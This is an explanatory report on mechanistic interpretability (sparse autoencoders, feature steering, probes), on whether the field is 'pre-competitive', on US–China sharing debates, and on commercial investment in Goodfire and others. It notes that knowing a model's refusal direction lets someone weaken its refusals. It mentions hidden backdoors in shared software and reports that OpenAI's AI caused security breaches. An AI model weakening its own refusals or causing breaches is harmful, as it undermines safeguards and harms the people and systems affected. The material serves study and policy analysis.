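# Commercialization of interpretability research and its standing as pre-competitive science

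## What interpretability research produces and what "pre-competitive" means

Interpretability research is the study of how neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and most other current AI, arrive at their outputs. Engineers train a network rather than writing its behaviour by hand, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs fit the training data. Nobody can tell just by reading the finished weights why the network gave one answer and not another, so interpretability researchers examine its internal computations to find out. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that has drawn most of the commercial interest, tries to reverse-engineer those computations into parts a person can understand.

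For much of the field's history, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies published their results for anyone to use, and many people in AI policy came to regard the work as pre-competitive. Competitors share pre-competitive research because it comes before any product and gives none of them a lasting advantage. If interpretability fits that description, rival firms lose little by pooling their results. The same may be true of rival states, which made the field a candidate for cooperation between them. Since 2024, however, investors have funded companies such as Goodfire that sell interpretability as a product. This may weaken the older view more for some results than for others, because anyone can use a published equation, while a company can keep a network it has trained private.

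### Activations, features and crowded neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, often thousands long. This list is the activation, and each position in it is, loosely speaking, a neuron. Nearly all interpretability work starts from activations because they contain the intermediate results of the model's computation.

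Researchers mostly can't read a model by labeling each neuron with one concept. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes how a single neuron can respond to several unrelated contexts. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of possible activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

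A toy case shows why this works. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must keep track of three concepts. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The first neuron now takes part in all three concepts, so its value alone is a poor guide to which are present. The concepts can still be recovered from both neurons together. If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with each direction is 1 for the first concept and −½ for the other two, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves only the correct reading. If two concepts are present, each reads ½, which is weaker but still detectable. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore depends on few concepts being active at once, which is usual in ordinary text, since a passage about cricket is seldom also about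 tax law.

### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning turns this around. If a model packs many sparse concepts into few numbers, a second network might unpack them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on a large collection of activations while the original model's weights stay fixed. It takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $n$ numbers, and computes a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of $m$ numbers, one for each candidate feature:

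$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ is a grid of trained weights, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ a list of trained offsets, and $\sigma$ a simple rule such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the long list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

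Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, written $\mathbf{w}_i$, is the direction of one feature, and the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of those directions. The full set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |f_i|$$

Here $x_j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ are the $j$-th numbers in the activation and in its copy, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The left-hand part measures how much the copy differs from the original. The right-hand part adds up the strengths of all the active features, so the autoencoder does better if it reconstructs each activation from only a few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

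With the penalty as stated, the autoencoder could halve every feature strength, double the length of every direction, and produce exactly the same copy for half the penalty. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a paper on how features emerge during a model's training, uses a version that prevents this by multiplying each strength by the length of its direction. Another variant, JumpReLU, used by He and colleagues, sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

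Researchers name features after training, either by reading the inputs that activate a feature most or by changing the feature and watching what the model does, the two methods that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. A low loss is not enough to show that a dictionary is good, so He and colleagues also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measured how much of its performance survived. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, allowing more active features barely changed how much of the variation in the original activations the rebuilt ones captured, but it generally brought the model's performance closer to normal. On the output of the attention layers, a dictionary of about 65,000 features recovered performance less reliably than one of about 16,000. The researchers suspect that the bigger dictionary split stable features into finer, less stable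 ones. The features in a dictionary therefore depend on choices made in training it as well as on what the model knows, and making those choices well takes some skill.

### Steering and probes

Once a researcher has a feature's direction, changing the model's behaviour takes one line of arithmetic. Feature steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

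A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it, and every later layer computes from $\mathbf{x}'$ as if the model had produced it on its own. The formula avoids the autoencoder's copying errors. Raising feature $i$ by $\alpha$ in the copy gives $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \alpha\mathbf{w}_i$, and adding back the part that the copy missed, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, gives $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{w}_i$, so the dictionary is used only to find the direction $\mathbf{w}_i$.

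He and colleagues tried to find the features that make a Qwen3 model refuse a request. They wrote one example, in which a user asks how to hack into a computer and an assistant declines, and recorded which features were active on the words of the refusal, how often and how strongly. They then steered with selected features to try to make the model refuse both harmless and harmful requests, and reported that this pushed it towards refusing. They counted any reply containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. The result is good evidence that the features cause the behaviour, but a model that declines everything would be useless as a product. It is harder to steer a model usefully without damaging its other abilities.

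A probe does a humbler job. It is a small classifier that reads activations and reports whether one property is present, for instance whether the user is asking about weapons. In its simplest form it computes

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x} + c)$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and researchers fit $\mathbf{v}$ and $c$ to examples that they have labelled beforehand. A probe can only find what its makers thought to look for, while a dictionary may turn up concepts that nobody listed. In return it is very cheap. For activations of 2,048 numbers, a probe has 2,049 trained parameters. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the same activations has about 268 million.

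Both techniques need access to the model's internals. Anyone can steer or probe an open-weight model, because its trained weights are free to download. Only the company that runs a closed model, and those it gives access to, can steer or probe it.

### What a laboratory has at the end

The most portable output is the method, meaning the equations above and the training recipes that make them work, because it can be shared in papers. For example, He and colleagues, working at a Chinese firm, built on the approach of Gemma Scope, a large set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for its own open-weight models. They used fourteen H20 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export controls.

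Trained dictionaries are less transferable, because each belongs to one place in one model and is of little use without that model. For Qwen3-1.7B alone, which is tiny by current standards, He and colleagues trained 336 autoencoders, covering 28 layers at three sites in each, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. They report that such training takes a lot of computation. It also requires software and computing pipelines that run a model over billions of tokens, collect the activations and feed them to the autoencoder. These pipelines can take just as long to build after a paper has described them.

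Laboratories also accumulate findings about particular models, such as which feature drives refusals, or that the autoencoders for Qwen3-1.7B did noticeably worse in a few early layers than in the layers before and after them. Only some of these findings carry over to other models. Finally, laboratories develop staff who know which settings fail and which plausible-looking features are junk. A company can publish everything it has done and still have an advantage in its staff, though it can lose that advantage if a competitor hires them.

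### "Pre-competitive" in law and industry

"Pre-competitive" is not a legal category in US antitrust law, which governs how far competitors may work together. Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, found no antitrust statute, regulation or court ruling that had ever recognised or defined the term. The law people usually have in mind, the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, does not use it. Congress passed the act to make joint research less risky for firms afraid of antitrust suits. It protects a "joint research and development venture", in which two or more parties work together on theoretical analysis, basic engineering techniques, the exchange of research information, or the practical application of findings for experiment and demonstration, including prototypes. The definition excludes agreements on producing or marketing products, and exchanges of information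 about prices and sales that the research does not reasonably require. Courts must judge a qualifying venture on its actual effects on competition and may not treat it as automatically illegal. If the partners have notified the government, a successful plaintiff recovers only actual damages instead of the triple damages normal in antitrust cases.

Two features of the Act matter for interpretability. First, Congress expressly let ventures work "on a protected and proprietary basis", including through patents and licences, so joint research did not have to be public. Second, Congress had extended the protection from joint research to joint production by 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* (2012).

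The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* did define the term, but for a different purpose: sheltering some government research funding from challenge by other members. It protected funding for up to 75 per cent of the costs of "industrial research" and up to 50 per cent of the costs of "pre-competitive development activity", which is the later stage of the two. Pre-competitive development covered turning research findings into a plan, blueprint or design for a product, process or service, up to and including "a first prototype which would not be capable of commercial use". It also included demonstration and pilot projects, provided they could not be converted to commercial exploitation. Members let these provisions lapse at the end of 1999, after five years, but the wording remains the most exact in any treaty.

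Feature steering fits this definition awkwardly. An experiment that makes a Qwen3 model refuse everything is clearly a non-commercial prototype, but the same equation becomes a service when it is used with a better-chosen feature behind a paid interface. Getting from one to the other requires nothing like the long development that turns a laboratory compound into a licensed drug. The Congressional Research Service notes more generally that the old "pipeline" picture, in which research comes first and products follow in distinct steps, is no longer considered valid, and that research in some fields is much closer to the market than the picture implies.

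Industry uses "pre-competitive" more loosely. Contreras and Vertinsky surveyed its use among pharmaceutical firms and the agencies that work with them, and found no single accepted definition. The uses shared the idea that pre-competitive material benefits the whole industry and gives no participant an edge over its peers. They also noticed that the label depends on who applies it. Drug companies regard many tools as shared inputs, but the firms that make those tools compete fiercely over them. Interpretability is much the same. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, might treat a better autoencoder as common infrastructure, while for a start-up that sells interpretability it is a product.

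Outside antitrust, one US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did make "pre-competitive" a formal category. Under its rules for the *Advanced Technology Program* (1994), a scheme that funded "pre-competitive generic technologies", NIST screened out proposals that did not meet its definition of the term. It treated potential competitors' willingness to commit significant resources to a joint venture as evidence that the research was pre-competitive. This is sensible, because firms know better than officials what is worth keeping to themselves. By the same reasoning, if companies stop putting money and results into a common pool, that is some evidence that the research is no longer pre-competitive, even if people still call it that.

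### From rival firms to rival states

All of these American arrangements had a national purpose. NIST admitted foreign-owned companies only under conditions that included a benefit to the US economy, and title to inventions had to go to companies incorporated in the United States. The semiconductor consortium SEMATECH, probably the most famous pre-competitive venture, began in 1987 because American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan and other countries, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*. Domestic rivals shared with each other to compete better with foreign companies. The claim that the United States and China can share interpretability because it is pre-competitive therefore uses the word well beyond its original meaning, which may be justified but needs a separate argument.

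Much of that argument has taken place around Track II dialogues, which are unofficial contacts between private citizens or groups from different countries. In *Topics for Track IIs*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, names two dangers. One is proliferation, the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. The other is unintended disclosure of how capable a country's or developer's systems already are. IAPS therefore favours safety methods with low "capabilities externalities", also known as capability spillover, which are gains in model performance that come out of safety research. A method could pass that test and still be worth a lot to paying customers, or fail it and be worth little.

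Because these considerations do not always go together, this report splits the claim that interpretability is pre-competitive into three questions, a division that none of the definitions above makes.

1. Does holding a result give a firm an advantage that customers pay for?
2. Can others obtain or rebuild the result cheaply?
3. Would a rival state gain from it?

Anyone can copy the equations for sparse autoencoders, so they make a poor trade secret, but a firm may still earn money by applying them well. Outsiders cannot rebuild a feature dictionary for a closed model without the model's activations, yet the dictionary might bring in no revenue if customers care only about the model's answers. A rival state that already has good models of its own could learn a lot from a steering method that makes models more capable, but almost nothing from a list of features in a model it cannot run. Anyone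 who claims that interpretability research is pre-competitive therefore has to specify which of these results the claim covers.

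## The policy argument for sharing interpretability between rival states

The argument for sharing interpretability research with a rival state rests on a broader one, that rivals can share AI safety research because it gives neither much of an edge. Scientists and policy researchers from the United States, China and other countries have made the broader argument repeatedly since 2023. They have written much less about interpretability itself, and in the main documents of the debate they do not call it "pre-competitive". The premise that it is pre-competitive is reconstructed from what they wrote about safety research in general.

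### Public goods and areas of mutual interest

Some of the earliest wording of this argument came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, and it had reached its fifth meeting by 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. At the first meeting, participants called AI safety "a global public good" and asked for "advances in safety shared widely" in a statement that appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

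In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot easily withhold from anyone. A published safety method fits this definition well. But a public good can still help some countries more than others, which worries rival governments. At later meetings, the scientists turned from research to rules. They drew up "red lines" in Beijing in 2024, and in Venice that autumn they discussed how to enforce them and prepare for emergencies, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes.

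Two conferences in Singapore produced more detailed wording. Researchers from frontier developers, government institutes and universities, including Chinese ones, agreed there on priorities for safety research. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written after the first conference in April 2025, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) described "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. They wrote that certain safety advances "offer minimal competitive edge while serving a common interest", and compared this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety.

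This is the pre-competitive premise, though not under that name, and it covers only "certain" advances. The examples that Song and colleagues mark as areas of mutual interest are risk thresholds, some research on dangerous capabilities, shared records of serious incidents, and assessments of how companies manage risk. They discuss interpretability elsewhere as a research priority, but do not mark it as an area of mutual interest. This is only weak evidence that they would exclude it, because they say they do not mark every example.

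The second conference, in May 2026, produced a more cautious version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) still says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party at "little to no competitive cost". But it adds that managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". It also describes areas of mutual interest as those where developers face minimal downside from collaborating, which is a weaker condition than wanting to share.

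One of their new examples is filters that remove child abuse material or bioweapon protocols from training data. They call these an area of mutual interest because the filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having that material in its data. Interpretability methods, at least, would also be easy to share, but interpretability could well fail the second condition because developers may benefit from understanding their models better.

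Bengio and colleagues again give interpretability no such label, and they are less confident about it than their predecessors were. They note that some frontier developers now use it to supplement safety evaluations and to monitor models while they run, but they say it is unclear how much practical value mechanistic techniques add over simpler ones. That doubt both supports and weakens the argument for sharing, because a tool that does no better than simpler methods gives nobody an edge, but a rival also has little reason to want it.

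The argument is roughly that some safety research gives competitors little or no edge, that they all suffer when AI systems cause harm, and that interpretability is safety research, so rivals can share it without giving up much advantage. This needs a reason to think that interpretability in particular gives little or no edge, and neither Singapore document contains one.

### A shared worry about opaque models

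Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, come closer to interpretability because they looked for concerns the two countries share. They collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. They then rated the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

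"Lack of interpretability and explainability" was rated moderate. Both sides considered it a problem that nobody can see how AI systems reach their outputs. The American documents expressed more optimism about rules and mechanisms that could help, while the Chinese ones mostly treated opacity as an inherent difficulty of the technology. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, wrote of an "interpretability risk". The category is broad, and a white paper's complaint about black boxes doesn't imply a view on specific methods such as sparse autoencoders.

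The rating has limitations. Siddiqui and colleagues relied on discussion among the researchers to keep the coding consistent and did not calculate formal agreement scores. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommended official talks on dangerous capabilities and on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. They also suggested technical standards for reliability and robustness, and cooperation on labelling AI-generated content. They did not recommend interpretability as a topic, although they proposed that scientists discuss how AI systems could help with safety work.

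Even a strong overlap would have left the sharing question open. Two governments can both worry about opaque models and each want to be first to fix them, especially if the fix also makes the models more useful. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* calls for more investment in interpretability, as aisafetychina noted in *Special Edition*. That also leaves the question open, because a government can want more interpretability research without wanting to share the results.

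### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines where cooperation becomes dangerous. It begins with the reasons that rivals have cooperated before. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States decided to share with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons themselves.

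They then set out four ways in which cooperating on AI safety could go wrong for a state.

1. It could advance the global frontier, making the most capable systems anywhere more capable.
2. It could advance a rival in particular, by narrowing the gap with the leader.
3. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as a country's digital infrastructure.
4. It could give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

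The first two are easy to confuse. If a joint project makes everyone's models ten per cent better, the leader keeps its lead, but the world has more capable models and perhaps less time to make them safe. If the project helps only the country that is behind, the frontier doesn't move, but the leader's advantage shrinks. A government that cares only about its lead will object to the second outcome and may hardly notice the first.

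The table below summarises how Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to four areas of safety work. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers, and evaluation covers tests of what models can do.

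| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes sensitive information | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only checks claims; some methods could reveal new properties of a model | Avoidable if both sides already know what is to be checked | Possible, since inspectors may see hardware or security details | Hidden backdoors could let a state fake compliance |
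| Protocols | Very low, since they mostly write down existing knowledge | Very low | Low if the parties avoid sensitive topics | No direct opening, though states can bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools also serve capabilities research | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Depends on what it builds on | Considerable: misuse of computers, tampering |
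| Evaluation | Unlikely directly | Real where it involves ways of drawing out hidden abilities | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing of models |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, but add that states need not avoid the other two. Interpretability is not one of the four. They chose areas where international cooperation was already emerging or where people had prominently called for it, and they describe their list as incomplete, so leaving out interpretability does not imply that they thought it too risky. The omission does suggest that, in April 2025, few people were prominently asking rival states to work on interpretability together.

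These documents are also connected, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between separate groups would. Siddiqui was a lead author of both this paper and the comparison of 44 documents, Bengio worked on this paper and both Singapore documents, and Song and colleagues cite this paper for their idea of mutual interest.

### The same four risks, applied to interpretability

Bucknall and colleagues leave interpretability out, but their distinction between verification and evaluation helps place it. Verification confirms something a developer has already claimed, while evaluation uncovers things nobody has claimed. In their example, checking whether a developer trained a model on a given dataset is verification, and finding out what data went into the model is evaluation. They also warn that some formal verification methods could reveal properties of a system that its developers did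 not know about. Interpretability aims to find such properties, so most of it belongs with evaluation, one of the two harder areas.

The answer also depends on what a state would share. The equations for a sparse autoencoder resemble the early Permissive Action Links, because a scientist can explain them fully without disclosing anything about a particular model. Applying them to an open-weight model adds little exposure, because the rival can already download the model.

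A dictionary for a closed frontier model, by contrast, reveals details of the model itself. Each direction in the dictionary contains as many numbers as the model's activations, so anyone who receives it learns how wide the model's layers are. The list of features also shows which subjects the model represents in detail, perhaps including some that its developer would rather not disclose. The think tank IAPS describes a similar risk, which it calls unintended capabilities disclosure. It also warns that explaining in detail during an audit how a developer checks its models for misuse might reveal facts about their architecture or training data.

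Findings about particular behaviours can be sensitive even when the model is public. Anyone who knows which internal direction controls a model's refusals can try to weaken those refusals as well as strengthen them. Bucknall and colleagues have the same worry about evaluations, because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance also help anyone else who wants that performance.

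Interpretability could still contribute to the easier area of verification. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Two states could similarly agree on a probe in advance, and the model's owner could run it and report only the reading. The rival would learn one number rather than receive a dictionary of the model's features. It would still need some assurance that the reading came from the real model, which would require trusted hardware or some other check, and that engineering problem is not yet fully solved.

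This kind of reasoning can show a government where the risks of sharing lie, but not how large they are. Bucknall and colleagues worked through examples without measuring anything, and they deliberately left aside the specific benefits of cooperating in each area. IAPS likewise chose not to say how much a state should sacrifice to avoid helping a rival. Two officials could accept every step above and still reach opposite conclusions about sharing, because one thinks interpretability will never improve a model by more than a percent or so, while the other expects it to make training far cheaper. To settle this, they would need to measure how much interpretability improves performance, what customers pay for it, and how quickly a rival could rebuild the work alone.

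### Whether interpretability makes models more capable

The main argument against sharing is capability spillover. IAPS's standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, and therefore safer in some ways, but also much more useful. A country that shares the technique therefore helps its rival build a better product.

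In their 2024 IAPS brief, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked for technical topics where cooperation would not advance AI capabilities, and chose three. Multi-agent safety improves how AI systems interact rather than the systems themselves. Power aversion aims to stop systems from acquiring influence they do not need, and would probably make them less capable at some tasks. Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour and serves mainly as a safeguard. Interpretability is not on the list. Guest and Williams write in a footnote that safety-motivated interpretability work "seems to have contributed to advances on increasing context length", the amount of text a model can handle at once.

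Guest and Williams cite the case of Hyena, a 2023 design by Michael Poli and colleagues. In most language models each token attends to the tokens before it, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples it. Hyena replaces attention with an operation that needs less computation. Its designers drew on small diagnostic tasks from interpretability research, such as recalling an item seen earlier in a sequence, to find out which designs kept the abilities that matter. Interpretability helped explain what attention was doing, which made it easier to look for a more efficient replacement. It was one influence among several, so Guest and Williams are right to hedge their claim with "seems", but it is plausible that interpretability helped in this way, and it could easily do so again.

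Cases like this worried interpretability researchers themselves. In April 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* on forums used by AI safety researchers. He supported the research but argued that people who came to understand AI systems well enough to advance the frontier should keep those results to themselves. Later that month, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan published *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* on the same forums. They thought the answer depended on how much a given result would help safety compared with how much it would help capabilities, and they recommended showing the riskier results to a few trusted people first while publishing the rest widely.

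The argument for publishing was also strong. Open results attract researchers to a small field and let outsiders find mistakes. Interpretability needed both in 2023. Withholding a result achieves little if another laboratory is about to discover it.

The pre-competitive premise is that no competitor gains an advantage over the others. In this debate, Soares feared a different danger, that everyone would gain and AI would become powerful before anybody could control it. He could therefore want a result kept quiet even if it benefited all companies equally, while an American official who cared only about staying ahead of China might be happy to publish it.

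### Companies' reasons to do the work

If interpretability gave no firm an edge, companies should be reluctant to pay for it, since their competitors would share the benefit. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It then considers companies' incentives to fund each approach, including their reputation, the burden of regulation and whether the research would make their products more useful.

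They singled out three areas, none of them mechanistic interpretability, that had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives later: multi-agent safety, systems designed to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them.

Multi-agent safety appears both there and on the IAPS list of topics that rivals can discuss at lower risk, probably not by coincidence. Research that does little for a company's products also does little for a rival's, so it is easy to share but hard to get funded. Interpretability attracts companies partly because it might make models more useful, which is also why a state would hesitate to share it. But companies also fund research to improve their reputation or satisfy regulators, so their funding doesn't always mean that sharing the research would help a rival.

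In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that researchers must learn to read the inner workings of AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He set a goal of being able to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027. He urged other companies to put more resources into interpretability and encouraged academics to join the field. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to gain a unique advantage, particularly in industries that place a high value on explanations for decisions, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves.

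Like supporters of sharing, Amodei wants many companies to do the research, but he expects competition to bring them in, whereas firms pool research when they believe it offers no competitive advantage. He was stating an intention, which is not evidence that the advantage exists. He also has a reason to talk up the rewards, since he hopes to spur rivals into safety research. Still, it is hard to keep describing the field as free of competition when the head of a leading developer says his company intends to compete.

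Amodei supports American export controls on advanced chips, and has argued that if the United States and other democracies had a clear lead in AI, they could use part of it to get interpretability right before building the most powerful systems. He thought that even a one- or two-year lead might determine whether the tools worked in time.

In Amodei's argument, a lead in chips gives a country time to work on interpretability, but the country doesn't have to keep the results secret. It could hold on to its hardware advantage while publishing every safety method it discovered, as the United States did with its early locks for nuclear weapons, and it would be safer if its rival's systems were also easier to inspect. Sharing would hurt the leader if the same methods helped the rival build better models, because the leader would then be slowing down to do research that speeds up its rival. For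 a government that accepts Amodei's reasoning, the decision to share therefore depends on how much the shared methods would improve the rival's capabilities, and none of these arguments includes an estimate of that.

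## Investment in interpretability companies since 2024

In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that his company, Anthropic, would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability. That month, Anthropic also bought shares in Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability. *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), by Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm that led the round, describes the purchase as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Investors in such rounds have to estimate what interpretability might earn, and the policy documents contain no such estimates.

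### Goodfire's three funding rounds

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath started Goodfire in San Francisco in 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting company that Ho co-founded, and McGrath had set up the interpretability team at DeepMind. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. It has announced three funding rounds.

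| Round | Date | Sum | Lead investor | Others include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital, Work-Bench |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt, Menlo, Lightspeed |

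Goodfire's funding rounds total $207 million over eighteen months. The company began by offering debugging tools. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) promised developers a way to look inside their models and precisely control the output, with less need for expensive retraining. By the time *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the Series B, Goodfire had a platform for studying, changing and monitoring models, and it was putting more effort into how customers train them. It now also offers Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

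The Series B valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. If that figure includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors got 12 per cent of the company for their $150 million. Anthropic is not among the investors listed in Goodfire's announcement or in the press release *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), published by Venture Capital Access Online. Both lists end with "others", so Anthropic may have bought more shares without being named. The Series B was Goodfire's latest announced round as of early December 2026.

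None of the three announcements gives a revenue figure, so outsiders cannot compare Goodfire's valuation with its sales. Some organisations do want the work done. Goodfire names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Prima Mente, which builds a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, among Goodfire's first customers.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

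OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, published by the technology news site The Information. Chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders reportedly spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. The Chinese financial news service Yicai relayed the report on 16 November 2026 in *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire*.

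The sum was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February, but nobody paid it, and a price a buyer explores is weaker evidence than one investors have paid. When Ho surveyed the market for safety services in December 2023, he thought frontier developers wanted red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), evaluations and data labelling, and he judged even that market to be small. Less than three years later, a frontier developer with a serious failure to explain went to an interpretability company.

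The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed "a possible acquisition or partnership". The difference matters for the premise that interpretability is pre-competitive. Under a partnership, OpenAI would get Goodfire's tools and some of its researchers' time, and Goodfire could keep serving other customers. An acquisition would also let OpenAI decide who else got them. If OpenAI was willing to pay billions extra for that control, it presumably did not regard interpretability as a shared resource.

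A buyer could have reasons to acquire Goodfire other than keeping its methods from competitors. Goodfire employs an unusually large share of the field's experienced researchers, and a buyer would get them all at once. OpenAI might also prefer not to show the internals of its closed models to a company that works for others, particularly one with Anthropic as a shareholder, and buying the company would remove that problem.

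### Smaller companies

The other firms selling interpretability are much smaller. Resect AI raised $25 million in September 2026, half the size of Goodfire's Series A seventeen months earlier. Reticular uses the features inside protein models to give biologists more control over the proteins they design. Wisent sells a way to control language models by changing their activations, for example to make them invent fewer facts. Tilde began with tools for interpreting and steering language models.

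Reticular's customers, and many of Goodfire's, are not frontier developers. A drug company that pays to understand a protein model wants a better drug and competes with other drug companies. Interpretability could therefore earn a lot of money in biology or finance while chatbot developers still have little to lose by sharing their interpretability research with each other.

### The case for raising venture money

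Before Goodfire existed, Ho (2023) gave his reasons for starting a company in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that a for-profit company can grow far more quickly than a non-profit because donors' generosity does not limit its growth, and that it would attract people who would never have joined a charity. Based on a comparison with finance and cybersecurity, he expected companies to spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their total AI budgets on risk and compliance, which would leave room for large businesses. He argued that start-ups would begin with customers' short-term problems and be well placed to tackle catastrophic risks later. He did not claim that for-profits were better in general, and he conceded that any venture-funded company has a relatively low chance of success.

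Marius Hobbhahn, co-author of the 2023 post on whether to publish interpretability research, replied to him in the comments. Hobbhahn was running Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had weighed the same choice. He warned that a company might build a product only to subsidise its research, then move its best people onto the product because its survival depended on it. His example was a firm that sets out to test the most dangerous models, finds that only a few developers make them, and gradually turns to the many customers with ordinary systems who will pay well. Each step would be easy to justify at the time, and some investors would have invested only because of the product.

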